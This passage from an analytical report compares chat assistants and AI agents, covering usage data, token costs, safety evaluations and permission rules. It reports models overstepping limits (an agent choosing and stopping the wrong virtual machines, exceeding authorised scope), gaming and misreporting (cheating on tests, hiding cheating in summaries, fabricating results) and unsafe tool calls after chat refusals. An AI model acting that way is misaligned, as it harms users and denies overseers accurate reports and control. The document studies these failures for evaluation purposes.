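In the first row, Codex users made up fewer than 1 per cent of users but produced about a sixth of the output. The average Codex user must therefore have generated at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. Use is similarly concentrated within professions. Engineers on business plans produced 88.3 per cent of their combined output tokens in Codex, but the average engineer's share was only 26.8 per cent, because a minority of heavy users accounted for most of the total.

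Token counts measure how much computing people use, but they are a poor guide to how much people value the result. One overnight coding job can use more tokens than hundreds of questions that mattered just as much to the people who asked them.

The best evidence that everyone will eventually move to agents comes from OpenAI's staff. Codex use in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20 per cent of output tokens by early April and roughly 75 per cent within another month. Clearly, people other than programmers found it useful. But OpenAI's staff had no usage limits, and the company was running training sessions to encourage them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what subscribers would choose when every long task counts against an allowance.

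People outside OpenAI were also delegating larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. In May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. A model estimated those times from a sample of 0.1 per cent of users, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) recommends treating the estimates as a sign of the trend rather than exact values.

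These usage logs end a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. At that time, someone who wanted an agent to build a spreadsheet from local files had good reason to use Codex. Once Chat and Work have fully merged, the same request could count as chat. Agent use would then appear to fall even if people delegated as much as before, unless OpenAI reports usage by steps or tool calls instead of by product.

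Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools available to agents, says that existing research concentrates on American platforms.

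### One model in two products

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into "automation", where the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77 per cent of business use through its API, which lets companies connect their own software to Claude. On Claude.ai, the chat product, the figure was about 50 per cent.

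Augmentation's share of Claude.ai conversations then barely changed, going from 52 per cent in November 2025 to 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Perhaps the people most eager to delegate were already using Claude Code. Automation is also different from agentic behaviour, since one of Anthropic's examples of automation is "translate this document", which a model can do in a single step.

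Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, which the report combines, and the average gap was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

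Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, ran 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions, against 10 per cent of those in chat and Cowork. But a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions on Sonnet, and it concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. If that is right, the same model works more like an assistant in one product and more like an agent in another, and much of the difference comes from the harness and people's habits.

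The gap between chat and the programming tool may come more from users' habits than from the harness. Someone who opens a programming tool to write a blog post probably likes to delegate, and might have handed Claude the post in a single prompt in chat too. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning users to a product. The gap is also fairly small for a scale that spans four points.

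In a 2026 study, Yang and colleagues at Perplexity, an AI search company, matched tasks across two of its products, Search and the more autonomous Computer. According to a summary by Johnston and colleagues, the study found that Computer did substantially more of the work than Search, finished sooner and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. Matching removes some of the difference between the tasks, but not between the people who choose each product. An earlier study of Perplexity's browser agent found that people used it for productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel, which are much the same subjects that people bring to an assistant.

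### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy covers Claude Code and tool calls made through the API. The median Claude Code turn took about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed. A person who asks a chat model to think hard about a question may wait as long. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that Claude Code was working on its own for more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months earlier. That figure is the 99.9th percentile, according to notes on the study by a third-party site, jc-aiwiki, so only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long.

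More experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose with the number of sessions. The rise seems to reflect growing trust, though it may also occur because people who distrust the agent stop using it, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group.

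About half of the tool calls through the API involved software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a few per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes a sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026. About half of the sessions with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, involved business operations or text, and a small share involved software. The earlier concentration on programming may therefore have been due as much to the products available as to limited demand for other uses.

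*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent about 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person.

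This supports Branwen's premise that people slow agents down. The employees responded partly by stepping aside, but they also devoted a larger share of sessions to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, up from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. People who supervise several agents at once need to see what each is doing, so heavy users outside programming may also want a separate view, even if everyone uses the same model.

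### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

Nolan cited a finding from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab to support her warning about the merged Claude's costs. By her summary, agentic coding tasks use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat.

The figure comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They had an agent called OpenHands attempt 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub, four times with each of eight models. They compared this with existing datasets of two simpler activities, single-round reasoning problems about code and conversations about code lasting several rounds. The abstract gives a ratio of 1,000 for both, but the body gives 3,500 for the reasoning problems and 1,200 for the conversations.

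The ratio doesn't measure the extra cost of sending the same question to an agent, because the agent had to find and repair a fault in a large project, while the chat model only had to discuss code. A merged assistant can answer a simple question in the first round of its loop, without calling a tool, so the cost should be close to that of ordinary chat. It may be somewhat higher, because the prompt also has to include instructions and descriptions of the available tools.

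Most of the agent's tokens came from reading the same material repeatedly. Like Codex, OpenHands sends the full history back to the model in every round. Bai and colleagues call the growth in input "exponential", but with this design it is closer to quadratic. If each of *n* rounds adds *k* tokens to the prompt, the total input is

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

Twice as many rounds therefore means about four times as much reading.

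### A worked example

Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. (OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 were $1.25 and $10.) A chat turn with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out costs

1,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 500 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.002 + $0.005 = $0.007

A task with 1,000 times as many tokens in the same mix, a million input and half a million output, costs $7. But agents use far more input than output. According to Flowstate's *Observations on AI agent token consumption*, a vendor's commentary on the study, the agentic tasks had 153 input tokens for every output token, compared with 1.33 in chat.

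By the formula, an agent that works for 38 rounds, adds 2,000 tokens to its prompt in each, and writes 18,000 tokens in total reads 1,482,000 tokens. The total is again 1.5 million, but the cost drops to $3.14 because nearly all of those tokens are now ones the agent reads, which are cheaper than the ones it writes.

Caching reduces the cost further. When a prompt starts with the same text as in the previous round, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for that text. In one of its rate cards, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, which would be $0.20 per million tokens here. The agent adds only 76,000 new tokens over the run, so the other 1,406,000 qualify for the discount.

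| Case | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost | Compared with the chat turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat turn | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.007 | 1 |
| 1,000 times the tokens, same mix | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 | $7.00 | 1,000 |
| 38-round agent, no caching | 1,482,000 | 0 | 18,000 | $3.14 | 449 |
| 38-round agent, with caching | 76,000 | 1,406,000 | 18,000 | $0.61 | 88 |

So a thousandfold difference in tokens may mean less than a hundredfold difference in price. Even with the discount, rereading is the largest cost in the last row, at 28 cents. Bai and colleagues found the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where cached input dominated the cost in every phase of the work.

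The example assumes that the cache never expires. If the provider discards the cached text while the agent waits for approval before its last round, rereading 74,000 tokens at full price adds about 13 cents, or a fifth of the total. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge for storing text in the cache. These are prices to customers, so the companies' own costs are presumably lower.

The cost of a task depends only loosely on whether an agent or an assistant does it. A rain alert that checks the forecast six times, with 1,000 tokens in and 50 out each time, costs 1.5 cents, about as much as two chat turns. A hard question that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs 20 cents, even with no tool calls. Anthropic found that, within chat and Cowork, a typical explanation at work used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times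 as many.

Token use in agentic work is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem and found that the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. Using more tokens did little to improve accuracy, and the runs with the highest counts often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The models' estimates of their own token use were consistently too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful task descriptions can substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks.

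Bai and colleagues argue that flat subscriptions suit chat because typical users consume a predictable, limited amount, and that this doesn't hold for agents. At the prices above, $20 pays for about 2,900 chat turns or 33 of the cached agent tasks. A company can offer almost unlimited chat for a fixed fee because few people will send thousands of messages a month, but it can't safely do the same for agentic work. This is the best economic reason to keep a light path for chat.

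### OpenAI's shared allowance

Until late 2026, OpenAI counted chat and agentic work separately. In July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*, ChatGPT Work shared a usage allowance with Codex, workspace agents and ChatGPT for Excel, and larger tasks used more of it. Chat had its own message limits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, standard business users get 15 messages a month at the expensive Pro setting in Chat, separate from their allowance for Work and Codex.

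A message limit is a poor measure of how much work an agent can do. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The top of each range is about nine times the bottom because one message can ask for a small correction or a day's work.

As part of its plan to merge Chat and Work, OpenAI decided to replace this arrangement in December 2026. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* sets out the new rules for the Plus, Pro and Business plans:

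- ChatGPT and Codex share one allowance, which OpenAI measures in tokens.
- More advanced models and more complex tasks generally use more of it.
- Instant chat, the setting for quick replies, uses none.
- A user who runs out can wait for a reset, move to a higher plan or buy credits.

When ChatGPT and Codex share a usage limit, OpenAI expects that most users won't have to wait for resets more often than before. Keverenge (2026) notes in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the allowance, so subscribers cannot check this. Business Today's *ChatGPT paid plans get combined Codex usage limit from December* reports that a small group was due to get the shared limit early.

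The new rules separate quick replies from everything else. A long proof that uses no tools will count against the allowance, and so will a coding job in Codex. Nothing in the rules bases the charge on tool use, though they are less clear about whether an Instant reply remains free if it includes a web search. OpenAI will therefore charge for effort, and agentic work will count because it usually takes a lot of it. Business contracts already work similarly. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise and Team plan* offers "virtually unlimited" use of Instant models, while advanced features draw on a pool of credits.

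Some subscribers dislike having chat and agents count against the same usage limit. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* quotes a user who planned to cancel, and notes that a person who uses ChatGPT for research and occasionally tries Codex could find the two competing for the same resources. Such users may be happy to use chat and agents in the same window but still want a separate usage limit for each.

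### Routing, effort and falling prices

A single assistant can answer easy questions cheaply by sending them to a small model or limiting how long a large one thinks, as OpenAI's ChatGPT does with its settings from Instant to Extra High. The need for cheap answers therefore doesn't by itself require a separate product. Most users may never notice when the assistant uses the cheaper method.

Routing has to be accurate, though, because sending a chat turn to an agent by mistake is expensive. If 1 per cent of 0.7-cent chat turns mistakenly triggered the 61-cent agent task, the average cost per turn would nearly double, to 1.3 cents. Sending an agent task to chat gives someone a hasty answer, which costs the company little at first but may lose it a customer. The assistant can reduce both kinds of error by starting cheaply and asking before it begins anything long, much as ChatGPT offered the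 cyclist an alert instead of setting one.

Falling prices also help. If the prices in the example fell by 90%, the agent task would cost about 6 cents, and $20 would cover more than 300 of them. The task would still cost 88 times as much as the chat turn, because both would become cheaper, but that ratio matters less to a company when both amounts are small. Agents can also use fewer tokens. On the same coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's K2 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

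But people tend to use more of something as it gets cheaper. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in the previous November, so the total bill would have risen even if prices had fallen tenfold. Those researchers are an extreme case because they have no usage limits. Ordinary subscribers will have a limited allowance, which they can conserve under the December rules by choosing Instant. This gives them a reason to keep some requests as plain chat even when the assistant could do more.

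## Whether tests of a chat model say anything about the same model as an agent

A merged assistant can use the same model to answer a question in one reply or work on it for an hour. In many standard tests of language models, researchers send a prompt and grade the single reply. If those grades also predicted how the model behaves as an agent, one set of tests could cover both uses.

### Errors and damage over many steps

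Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37, so a model that seems almost perfect on single steps would fail nearly two-thirds of its 100-step tasks.

Real tasks rarely fit these assumptions. An agent that receives an error message can try something else, so a failed step need not end the task. Failures also cluster, because a model that misunderstands a project will get many steps wrong but may get none wrong if it understands the project. Both effects make agents more reliable on long tasks than the formula implies. But the model also rereads the record of its own work at every step, so one wrong figure can lead to others, and a longer record may be harder to use well. The table uses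 invented numbers to show how much this could matter.

| What happens over 100 steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently | 37% |
| The same, but the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten | 90% |
| Steps succeed 99.9% of the time in nine-tenths of tasks and 90.9% in the rest | 81% |
| Success per step falls steadily from 99% to 97% as the record grows | 13% |

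A test of single steps from fresh prompts would give a score of about 99 per cent in all four cases, so it can't distinguish an agent that completes nine tasks in ten from one that completes about one in eight.

Rare harmful actions add up in the same way. If a model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something its user would strongly object to, it will do so at least once in about 18 per cent of 200-step runs.

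An agent's mistakes can also do damage that a wrong answer doesn't. The cyclist can ignore bad advice about moving the meeting, but if the assistant moves it to the wrong day, the friend has already received the new time. A test for this kind of mistake has to include something the model can damage. In one such test from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), evaluators insert a user's own changes into a coding environment and check whether the model completes its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 on preserving the changes, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Both models scored only 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

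### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Safety training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests, and the usual test is whether it writes a refusal. Researchers have tested models on harmful tasks with several steps since at least 2024, when the AgentHarm benchmark was released. More recent studies test more directly whether refusals carry over to agents by giving the same model the same request with and without tools.

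For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and more pressure in the wording. Half of the sets were harmful and half harmless. The tools could place trades, retrieve patient records and change grades, among other things. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required authorisation.

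They ran five open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The last column in the table below is a calculation from their published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
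| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat partly predicts safe behaviour with tools. The third column would contain only zeros if the prediction were perfect, and would match the fourth if refusals had no predictive value. For Llama and Gemma, the rate of unsafe calls is about half as high when the model refused in chat. For Qwen and Command R, the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

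Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls, mainly because it rarely uses tools. It made a call for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also made calls for only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama. A customer who chose it for its low rate of unsafe calls would get an agent that often fails to act when it should.

The chat prompts don't mention tools and the tool prompts name specific ones, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than from access to tools. Gupta and colleagues also used a minimal harness with no planning or memory, so they measured whether a model would make a harmful tool call, not how it would behave over a long task.

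The harness's standing instructions greatly affected how often some models made unsafe calls. Gemma made them for 25 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat when the instruction was neutral, and for 3 per cent when it included explicit safety reminders. With the same change, Llama's rate fell from 37 to 11 per cent, but Mistral's fell only from 25 to 23. An instruction that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's rate to 49 per cent. Two companies could therefore build products on the same model and cite the same chat tests, yet have quite different rates of unsafe calls.

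Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause and found a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and is linked to refusal. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted an unsafe call fairly well. But restoring the activity to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and did so mostly by stopping the model from making any call. Written refusals and decisions about tools seem to depend partly on the same mechanism.

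Training experiments also suggest that what a model learns in one use, chat or agentic, can change its behaviour in the other. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained small open-weight models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without tools. In three combinations of model and training method, the model then made fewer tool calls in response to harmful requests and still used its tool for harmless ones. Some harmful calls remained, and the researchers ran each method only once. Hahm and colleagues had found that harmless agentic training weakened refusals.

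In their main experiment, Nawal and colleagues gave seven models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page. The models' only tool fetched the page. They called it 95 to 100 per cent of the time when asked to summarise the same pages, but the rate ranged from 8 to 90 per cent with the harmful requests.

A written refusal accompanied 33.6 per cent of the tool calls made in response to harmful requests. A grader who read only the text would have recorded these as safe. The tool could only read a page, so the call itself did little harm and a refusal afterwards may have been enough, but the refusal would have come too late if the tool had sent money.

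Counting only tool calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Mistral-7B called the tool for just 8 per cent of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often answered from its own knowledge without fetching the page. When Nawal and colleagues included those answers, it gave harmful responses to 67 per cent of the requests, the third-highest rate of the seven.

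These are mostly small or old models, and developers of leading commercial systems probably train their models more directly to refuse harmful tool calls. But Nawal and colleagues also found the gap in three commercial models, which called the tool for 21 to 44 per cent of the harmful requests.

### One model, two simulations

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol gives better evidence about current commercial models. Before releasing the model in July 2026, OpenAI simulated how it would behave in two settings and compared it with GPT-5.5 in each.

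OpenAI simulated chats by taking past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removing the last reply and having each model write a new one. An automated judge then labelled any misbehaviour. OpenAI simulated agentic work in the same way, using coding tasks that its own staff had given to agents. Coding agents change files as they work, so OpenAI needed another model to imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from that time.

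Sol did better than GPT-5.5 in chat but worse in the coding tasks. In chat, it misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30 per cent less often and concealed uncertainty about 10 per cent less often. OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. In the coding tasks, Sol more often took actions at severity level 3, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a member of staff authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the work running on them, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

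From the chat simulation alone, the company would have concluded that the new model was more honest about its work than the old one, but its staff saw the new model fabricate research results when it worked as an agent.

OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use often. The two simulations differ in users, tasks and reasoning effort as well as in access to tools, so the cause is harder to identify. But a customer who delegates long tasks would probably choose similar settings. The simulated coding runs were fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI also stresses that such actions remained rare. The figures came from its own staff's work, so they are a poor guide to rates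 among customers.

Agentic tests do not always agree with each other either, so a single score cannot show whether a model is safer as an agent than the previous one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of cybersecurity samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15 per cent. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its own measurement robust.

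AISI also gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossible targets. The model often described its strategy in its private reasoning as cheating, then played this down or left it out in its summary for the user. This is a problem for any test that grades the final message, where the misconduct is hardest to see.

Prompted by a real incident in July, OpenAI later built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when its task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a kind of failure that plain chat tests cannot detect. But zero failures in, say, 100 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar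 caution to it, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The same model in two harnesses

A model's score on a task can also change when only the harness differs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on 3 September 2026 and reported them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

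| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over from one request to the next | notes that the model chooses to keep | the model's hidden reasoning, with a condensed version of long conversations |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | about $26,000 | about $19,000 |

A model often has to try an action, see what changes and revise its theory of the game. In the standard harness, the model loses anything it doesn't write down before the next request and may have to work out the same rule again. The adapter, which uses features specific to OpenAI's models, preserves much more of that work. This also helps explain why the adapter's better result cost less. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were more than three times as fast, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number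 came from a harness, not the model*.

TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game. But ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in more than one way, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the effects of those differences.

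The effect also appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two changes for that model, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. With both changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

Many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's, compared its score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so it is still much better than Sol, but more than a third of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

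A test of single replies would hardly measure any of this, because a first reply has no earlier reasoning to preserve. A model with the same weights and the same chat scores can therefore play at a mediocre or a nearly perfect level. ARC-AGI-3 probably exaggerates the effect, since playing a game with hidden rules depends mostly on remembering what happened. Looking up a forecast and setting an alert would depend much less on memory.

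A developer can make a system more capable by improving the harness, without retraining the model. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities in a weak harness may therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability that a customer later enables with better memory. OpenAI acknowledges in its cards for GPT-5.6 that its capability results are lower bounds, and that other "scaffolding" (another word for the harness) could produce behaviour its tests missed.

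### OpenAI's July and August cards

OpenAI tuned a separate version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and published a second system card for it, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The July card covers the version that remained in Work and Codex. The two cards show which tests OpenAI considers necessary for each use.

| Test | July card (Sol in Work and Codex) | August card (Sol in Chat) |
|---|---|---|
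| Leaving a user's data intact | 0.83 | not reported |
| Asking before a financial transaction | 0.98 | not reported |
| Misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | more severe actions than GPT-5.5 | not reported |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, for users under 18 | not reported | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders, for users under 18 | not reported | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.953 | 0.961 |
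| Health questions from clinicians, adjusted for length | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| Resisting instructions hidden in connected apps | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hacking puzzles (capture the flag) | 96.7% | 97.06% |

The tests are divided less clearly than the products. OpenAI tested both versions for emotional reliance, health advice and factual errors, although few people confide in a coding agent. This may be because the July model was also available at first for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The August card adds the tests for teenagers and two more sets of factual questions, one on difficult medical, legal and financial matters.

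Scores from the two cards are only roughly comparable. For the August safety tests, OpenAI used the lowest reasoning setting because most people use it in Chat. The lower health score may therefore be due to the lower reasoning setting rather than the tuning.

The August card includes a few direct comparisons between the versions. When the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, the July version succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time and the August version 5.3 per cent. On designing DNA sequences, the figures were 13.7 and 12.6 per cent. The July version responded safely to 94.3 per cent of requests about severe biological threats, and the August version to 95.4 per cent. These differences are small, so tuning for conversation seems to have barely changed the model's dangerous knowledge or how often it shares that knowledge in writing.

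OpenAI did not run its tests of AI self-improvement on the August models, because Sol performed much like the July version on several measures of intelligence. It did run long agentic hacking tests. In one set, the model has to carry an attack through a simulated computer network, and it passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. The chat version of Sol passed 10 of the 12 scenarios that OpenAI scored.

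OpenAI tested what the chat model could do as an agent if someone tried to misuse it. Apart from its resistance to hidden instructions, OpenAI reported no tests of how the model behaves when it uses tools for an ordinary user. That is reasonable if the model can do little damage in Chat. For example, a model that only searches the web cannot delete a virtual machine. Leaving those tests out becomes harder to justify as Chat gains abilities, and OpenAI plans to merge it with Work. Results for the July version may not substitute for the missing tests, because tuning is meant to change how a model behaves, even if it barely changes what the model knows.

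OpenAI has continued to publish separate reports on updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, which is not available in Chat. Clubic reported evaluation results for GPT-6.2 in Chat that cover emotional dependence and rules for protecting teenagers, much like the August additions.

Anthropic has reported both kinds of test in a single document. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers conversations and has a separate chapter on agentic safety. This suits a company that appears to offer one version of each model for all uses. It also shows that agentic behaviour can still be examined separately when tests of it are absorbed into those of a general-purpose assistant.

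### Testing the model or testing the product

Gupta et al. and Nawal et al. both conclude that evaluators should examine a model's actions directly and not treat written refusals as a substitute. Developers could do this by testing each new model once as an agent, in a standard harness, even if they intend it only for chat. Everyone who builds on the model could then use the results.

This would have caught the difference between Sol's chat and coding behaviour. It also avoids deciding which products count as agents, since any model could be run in a loop. But the results would apply to a harness that few customers use, and they might not hold in others. Changing the instructions moved Gupta and colleagues' rates by more than 20 points in some models, and changing the memory moved Astra's score by 37 points.

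The alternative is to test each deployed combination of model, harness and permission level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) comes close to this, covering the model together with the product's tools and its connections to services such as Google Drive. Testing the combination can find faults that testing the model alone would miss, such as a connection that lets the agent delete files it should only read.

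Few companies publish tests of this kind. Staufer and colleagues found them for only four of 30 agents. For most of the others, the model's developer has probably done some testing of the model, but there is no published evidence about the parts that the product's maker added. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, but customers can't take those into account.

The main objection to testing every combination is that there are so many. Three models, four reasoning settings, five sets of tools and three permission levels make 180 combinations. To be 95 per cent confident that a serious failure occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without such a failure. At 61 cents a run, the price of the cached agent task in the earlier example, testing would cost about $1,800 for one combination and $330,000 for all of them. A large developer could easily afford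 this, but a small company that changes its instructions every week could not. Longer tasks would cost far more.

Testers can reduce the number of tests for dangerous abilities by starting with the strongest harness and the highest reasoning setting, as OpenAI does at least for reasoning. If the model fails at a task with that setup, it will probably fail in weaker products too. This works less well for misbehaviour, because more thinking or a different instruction can make a model either more careful or more likely to persist. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders helped Gemma greatly but Mistral hardly at all, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the instructions alone.

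Neither proposal is sufficient alone, but they suit different organisations. The developer has the weights and the money to test the model as an agent in a strong harness, and only it can retrain the model if the results are bad. The company that deploys the model knows which files the agent can reach and whether it must ask before acting, and can test those few features whenever they change. A company that does both jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has no separate deployer to run the second set of tests.

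A change in an assistant's permissions is the most useful trigger for retesting it. When an assistant that could only read a calendar is allowed to edit it, its weights, name and chat scores may all stay the same, but its mistakes can now affect other people.

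## Where companies and governments draw the line for oversight

A rule about AI can apply to a model, a product, or an action a system may take. The difference matters once a company merges an agent into its assistant. A rule for a model covers every product that runs on it, while a rule for a product may stop applying, or apply to much more, when the company rearranges its apps. A rule for an action, such as "ask before spending money", applies whatever the app is called. Companies mostly use action rules for their own assistants and agents. Governments use all three kinds, sometimes in the same law.

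### Permission levels inside one assistant

OpenAI's first separate agent, Operator, already had rules of this kind. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions, refusals of high-risk tasks, and active monitoring. Operator became part of ChatGPT within six months, but OpenAI kept the idea of confirming critical actions, and its always-on dots have a more elaborate version of it.

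The strictest rule for dots covers the read-only research they do when they have no task. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help page on the limits. A dot may save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Neither the user's settings nor the dot can lift this restriction.

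OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, follow built-in rules on when to act alone and when to ask, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Users can adjust these by writing Custom Rules. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that the rules set which actions a dot may take independently, which need approval and which it may never take. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that a dot needs the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

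For the cyclist, a dot could check the evening forecast without being asked, because that only involves reading. Moving the 6:30 meeting would come under the action rules, so whether the dot did it alone would depend on a setting. A user can now choose, for each kind of action, whether the system works as a tool or an agent in Karnofsky's sense.

Users have to word those choices carefully. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a dot that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy, and that approval for one email does not cover later ones. A human assistant would probably understand both points without being told.

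OpenAI's dots, ChatGPT, Work and Codex share the same plugin permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "always ask" option, which covers both reading and making changes, and another that allows reading without a prompt. Sharing permissions saves users from setting them up again in each product. But someone who connected an email account to ask one question in Chat may not expect an always-on agent to use the same connection months later.

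ChatGPT's desktop app also offers several permission levels for work on a computer, which OpenAI's *Permission modes* describes:

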